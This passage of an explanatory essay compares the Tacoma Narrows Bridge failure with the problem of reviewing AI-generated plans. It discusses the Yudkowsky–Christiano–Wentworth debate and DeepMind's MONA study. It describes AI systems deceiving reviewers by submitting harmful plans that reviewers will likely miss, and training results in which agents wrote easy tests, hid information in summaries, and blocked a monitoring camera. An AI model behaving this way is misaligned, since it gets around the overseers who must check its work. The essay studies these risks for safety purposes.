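Petroski favours the explanation of the engineers Billah and Scanlan, who argue that the deck's twisting produced swirls of air that fed energy back into the twisting. Such a twist dies away below a certain wind speed and grows above it. The deck twisted once every five seconds, so growth of only 1% per cycle would make the twist about 200 times larger after 45 minutes. Many textbooks instead blame resonance, in which regular pushes from the wind match the bridge's natural rhythm. But the swirls that the deck would normally shed in that wind come about once a second, too often to match the twisting.

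A federal board investigated the collapse. Its report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), predates this explanation and attributes the motion to turbulent wind. Griggs (2022) reprints the conclusions in the second part of his article. The board found that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that engineers usually considered. Nobody had realised that the wind forces known to have wrecked smaller, lighter bridges could affect one of this size.

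The board also concluded that the federal agencies were "entirely justified" in relying on the consultants' experience and reputation. That is generous, because a reputation is a kind of precedent, and Moisseiff had earned his mostly by advising on wider and heavier bridges. Tacoma was the first suspension bridge for which he was chief structural designer. Othmar Ammann, one of the board's three members, had worked extensively with Moisseiff.

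Some of the missing knowledge was available in libraries. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, had studied the early failures and called storms the "greatest enemies of suspension bridges", according to Petroski (2007). His remedies were weight, stiffness and diagonal stays. Later designers gradually dropped them because bridges without stays also stood. Four months after the collapse, Columbia professor J. K. Finch published a history of wind failures and argued that engineers had forgotten them, according to WSDOT's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*. A reviewer could have compiled the same history in 1938 without any new physics.

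### When engineers stretch a proven form

In 1977 Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents and found a pattern in some of the best-known bridge failures. Brady summarises the pattern in *The 30-year failure cycle*. Engineers develop a successful type of bridge, then build longer or more slender versions. An effect too small to matter in the early bridges grows with scale until one collapses. By then, designers have forgotten the assumptions behind their methods.

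The Dee Bridge in England, which collapsed in 1847, fits the pattern. Its builders joined cast-iron beams end to end and reinforced them with wrought iron. Petroski recounts in American Scientist (2004) that the government inspector disliked this kind of construction but had virtually admitted approving the bridge because so many similar ones seemed to work. Those bridges were all shorter than the Dee Bridge, which was the longest of its type at almost 100 feet.

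The other cases are the Tay Bridge in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907, Tacoma in 1940 and two box-girder bridges in 1970. The gaps between them are all close to 30 years, roughly the time one generation of engineers takes to replace another. Sibly and Walker offered this pattern as a point for discussion rather than "a serious observation", and it calls for caution because five evenly spaced dates are easy to find among 143 accidents. The Tay Bridge also fits poorly, because none of its spans was longer than spans engineers had already built, and the inquiry blamed bad construction and maintenance as well as bad design.

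Petroski extended the pattern and suggested that a cable-stayed bridge might fail around 2000, but none did. Two footbridges, in Paris and London, swayed alarmingly when they opened in 1999 and 2000, and Petroski counts these as the next case. They illustrate how a small effect, the sideways push of people's feet, became important. But if swaying footbridges can count as the predicted collapse of a cable-stayed bridge, the prediction is too flexible to be a good test.

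The study also leaves out cases where engineers extended a bridge design successfully. The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record span and has had no trouble with wind. Sibly and Walker's pattern is therefore a reason to ask which small effects will grow in a larger design, but we can't use it to estimate how likely the design is to fail.

Before a footbridge in Paris opened, 150 people danced on it to a beat chosen to reveal weaknesses, but even this trial didn't reveal the problem because it tested the wrong kind of movement. On opening day, the bridge began to sway under ordinary walkers, who fell into step to keep their balance and made it sway more. The city could close the bridge the same day, so the mistake did little harm.

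### Surprising AI designs that people could test

AI systems have also produced designs that experts did not expect. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo estimated that a human would choose its 37th move in the second game about once in 10,000 times. Some commentators thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game, and experts came to admire the move.

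Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, and a bad move can do no worse than lose the game. Players can also return to the position and try other moves, which is better evidence of a move's quality than one win. But a strange move is not necessarily a good one. In the fourth game, AlphaGo made a mistake on move 79, kept estimating its chance of winning at about 70% for several moves, and lost. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, another superhuman Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, which would have been hard to predict from KataGo's record against ordinary opponents.

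Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), mostly at Princeton University, used AI to design the tiny metal structures that guide signals on a radio chip. A neural network predicted how each layout would behave, and a search program kept improving the layouts. The results look like random patterns, and Sengupta has said that humans cannot really understand them. The researchers could still simulate the structures with established physics, manufacture some and measure the signals. A faulty sample would have wasted money and time but would not have hurt anyone.

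Such measurements apply only to the conditions of the test. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a program that imitates evolution to configure a chip to tell two tones apart. The chip worked, and parts of the circuit with no visible connection to the output turned out to matter. But it was reliable only within the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved. Someone who did not know why it worked could not have predicted this limit from the wiring.

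People can sometimes learn what a system has discovered. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for patterns in the internal calculations of AlphaZero, a chess program much stronger than any person. They kept ideas that were rare in human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

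Four players are too few to rule out the effect of practice. The researchers also counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, which is reasonable for chess because AlphaZero's moves have won many games. The same standard would be circular for an untried plan, since the reviewers would be learning to agree with the planner.

### Can people judge plans they could not devise?

Some plans are hard to test in these ways because a failure would be too harmful or no safe trial resembles the real thing. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that human review can't make such plans safe if the planner is much smarter than the reviewers.

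The argument is that people would ask such a system for a plan because it knows things they don't, or can work out consequences they can't, and that reviewers will miss those same consequences. Yudkowsky compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the Middle Ages. They could follow the drawings but would not know why the air came out cold, because the machine depends on physics they had not discovered.

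Yudkowsky also assumes that the system may have aims of its own and try to get a harmful plan approved. That makes the reviewers' average success rate misleading. Suppose reviewers catch 99% of harmful plans. If a system can think of 1,000 harmful plans and predict which ones the reviewers will miss, it will submit one of the roughly ten they would miss.

Paul Christiano, who had led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks the claim is probably wrong and certainly overconfident, because in almost every field of research, checking a result is much easier than producing it. Finding the factors of 2,021 may take a dozen or more divisions, but one multiplication confirms that 43 × 47 is right. Christiano also expects AI systems to help people evaluate other systems' work, and he thinks the most useful outputs may be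 pieces of research that people can check one at a time, instead of a single plan.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the general rule that checking a solution is easier than finding one. The standard examples in computer science come from a class of problems called NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. Many other problems lack this property. For example, proving that a chess move is the best one available can take as much analysis as finding it. A claim that a plan has no harmful effects is also hard to verify, because no single observation can confirm it, though one harmful effect would disprove it.

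Wentworth's everyday example is also an air conditioner. A portable model with one hose blows hot air outdoors, which draws warm air in through gaps elsewhere in the house. The buyer feels the cold air in front of the machine and may never notice the warm air coming in. The buyer could easily measure the temperature in other rooms, but would first have to suspect a problem.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge supports part of each argument. Christiano can point out that Farquharson did not need to be a better bridge designer than Moisseiff to learn something important from a model. Several reviewers had read the plans without finding the weakness, and more arithmetic might not have helped them. The engineer Joachim Scheer surveyed bridge failures (reviewed in The Happy Pontist's *Failed Bridges*, 2010) and found hardly any that more detailed calculation could have prevented. The failures usually came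 from a possibility that nobody had included in the calculation.

Wentworth's point explains what happened to Condron. He had a doubt and asked an expert about sideways movement. The answer was reassuring and may well have been correct, but the danger was twisting. Testing a model in a wind tunnel was easy compared with designing the bridge, but someone first had to think that wind might make the deck oscillate.

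The reviewers' failure to foresee this also fits Yudkowsky's view that people judge a plan using only what they know. But the bridge is an imperfect test of his argument, because Moisseiff knew no more about the danger than the reviewers did. After the collapse, he said he was "completely at a loss to explain" it. He also had no wish to mislead anyone, so his case is closer to that of an AI system that makes an honest mistake its reviewers share. A planner that understood the danger and wanted to hide it would be harder to catch, since it could choose a design that behaved well in the expected tests.

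Christiano's argument is strongest for things that people can run or measure, such as a chip or the attack on HAWK, and Yudkowsky's is strongest for a plan that people must carry out all at once, from a planner that may want to deceive them. How often people will face such a plan depends partly on how they choose to train and use these systems.

### Rewarding only what an overseer approves

One proposal is to train AI agents so that they have no reason to make plans their overseers can't follow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, call their version MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to repeat actions that lead to rewards, including rewards many steps later. An early action can therefore seem good only because it sets up a trick. MONA removes the later rewards and replaces them with an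 overseer's judgment of whether the step looks useful:

ordinary training: value of a step = reward now + later rewards

MONA: value of a step = reward now + overseer's approval

The researchers tried this in three simple settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write easy tests because passing them earned a reward at the second step. MONA did not credit the first step with that later reward, and the overseer had no reason to approve of easy tests, so the model did not learn to write them.

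In the second setting, a model summarised loan applications and then made decisions from the summaries. Ordinary training led it to use the summaries to hide information about a personal characteristic it was supposed to ignore. In the third, an agent in a small grid world earned rewards for pushing boxes into a hole, and a camera was meant to stop it after one box. Ordinary training led the agent to block the camera, but MONA prevented both this and the hiding of information in the loan summaries.

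These tasks are much simpler than running a company or designing a bridge, and the researchers already knew which tricks to look for. MONA also does not stop an agent from cheating within a single step. Its main drawback is that if the overseer fails to see the point of an early step in a good strategy, the agent can't learn that strategy from its eventual success. For example, a human overseer who thought move 37 was a mistake would have discouraged it.

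MONA would not have prevented the Tacoma collapse either, because the reviewers sincerely approved of the design. It protects against an agent that learns to exploit what its overseers miss, but not against a mistake the overseers would make themselves.

### Smaller steps, familiar plans and limits on ability

Another response is to carry out an unfamiliar plan in small, reversible steps and check the results before going on. If bridge engineers had allowed each new design to exceed the narrowest existing ratio by only 10%, they would have needed five bridges to get from the Golden Gate's 1:47 to Tacoma's 1:72, which would have taken a decade at two years per bridge. One of the intermediate bridges might have moved enough to alarm people without collapsing.

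But the warning helps only if people act on it. The authority at Tacoma watched the deck move for months and kept the bridge open while it looked for a remedy. Some plans also cannot be carried out in small steps, and steps that are harmless alone can add up to a harmful result. An agent that cancels one spare-parts contract a week may do no visible harm until a factory has no spares left.

Reviewers could instead reject any plan they do not understand. This would rule out many deceptive plans, but also the Princeton chips, which work even though nobody can explain their shapes. It also depends on reviewers knowing the limits of their understanding. The three engineers who approved the Tacoma design thought they understood it, and they had a respected theory to support them. A more useful rule would require reviewers to state the range over which the theory has been tested, and to ask for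 an experiment when a design falls outside it. Work like the AlphaZero study could gradually widen the range of plans that people understand.

The last proposal is to limit the planners themselves. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November 2026 that AI companies agree to limit how far their systems exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. This would give reviewers time to improve their methods, but it would delay useful discoveries and work poorly if some developers refused to take part.

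The companies would also need to measure ability. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on the wrong quantity can give false reassurance. If the bridge authority had set a minimum width-to-span ratio of 1:67, Eldridge's design would have met it, but so would a bridge a few feet wider than Moisseiff's with the same shallow girders.
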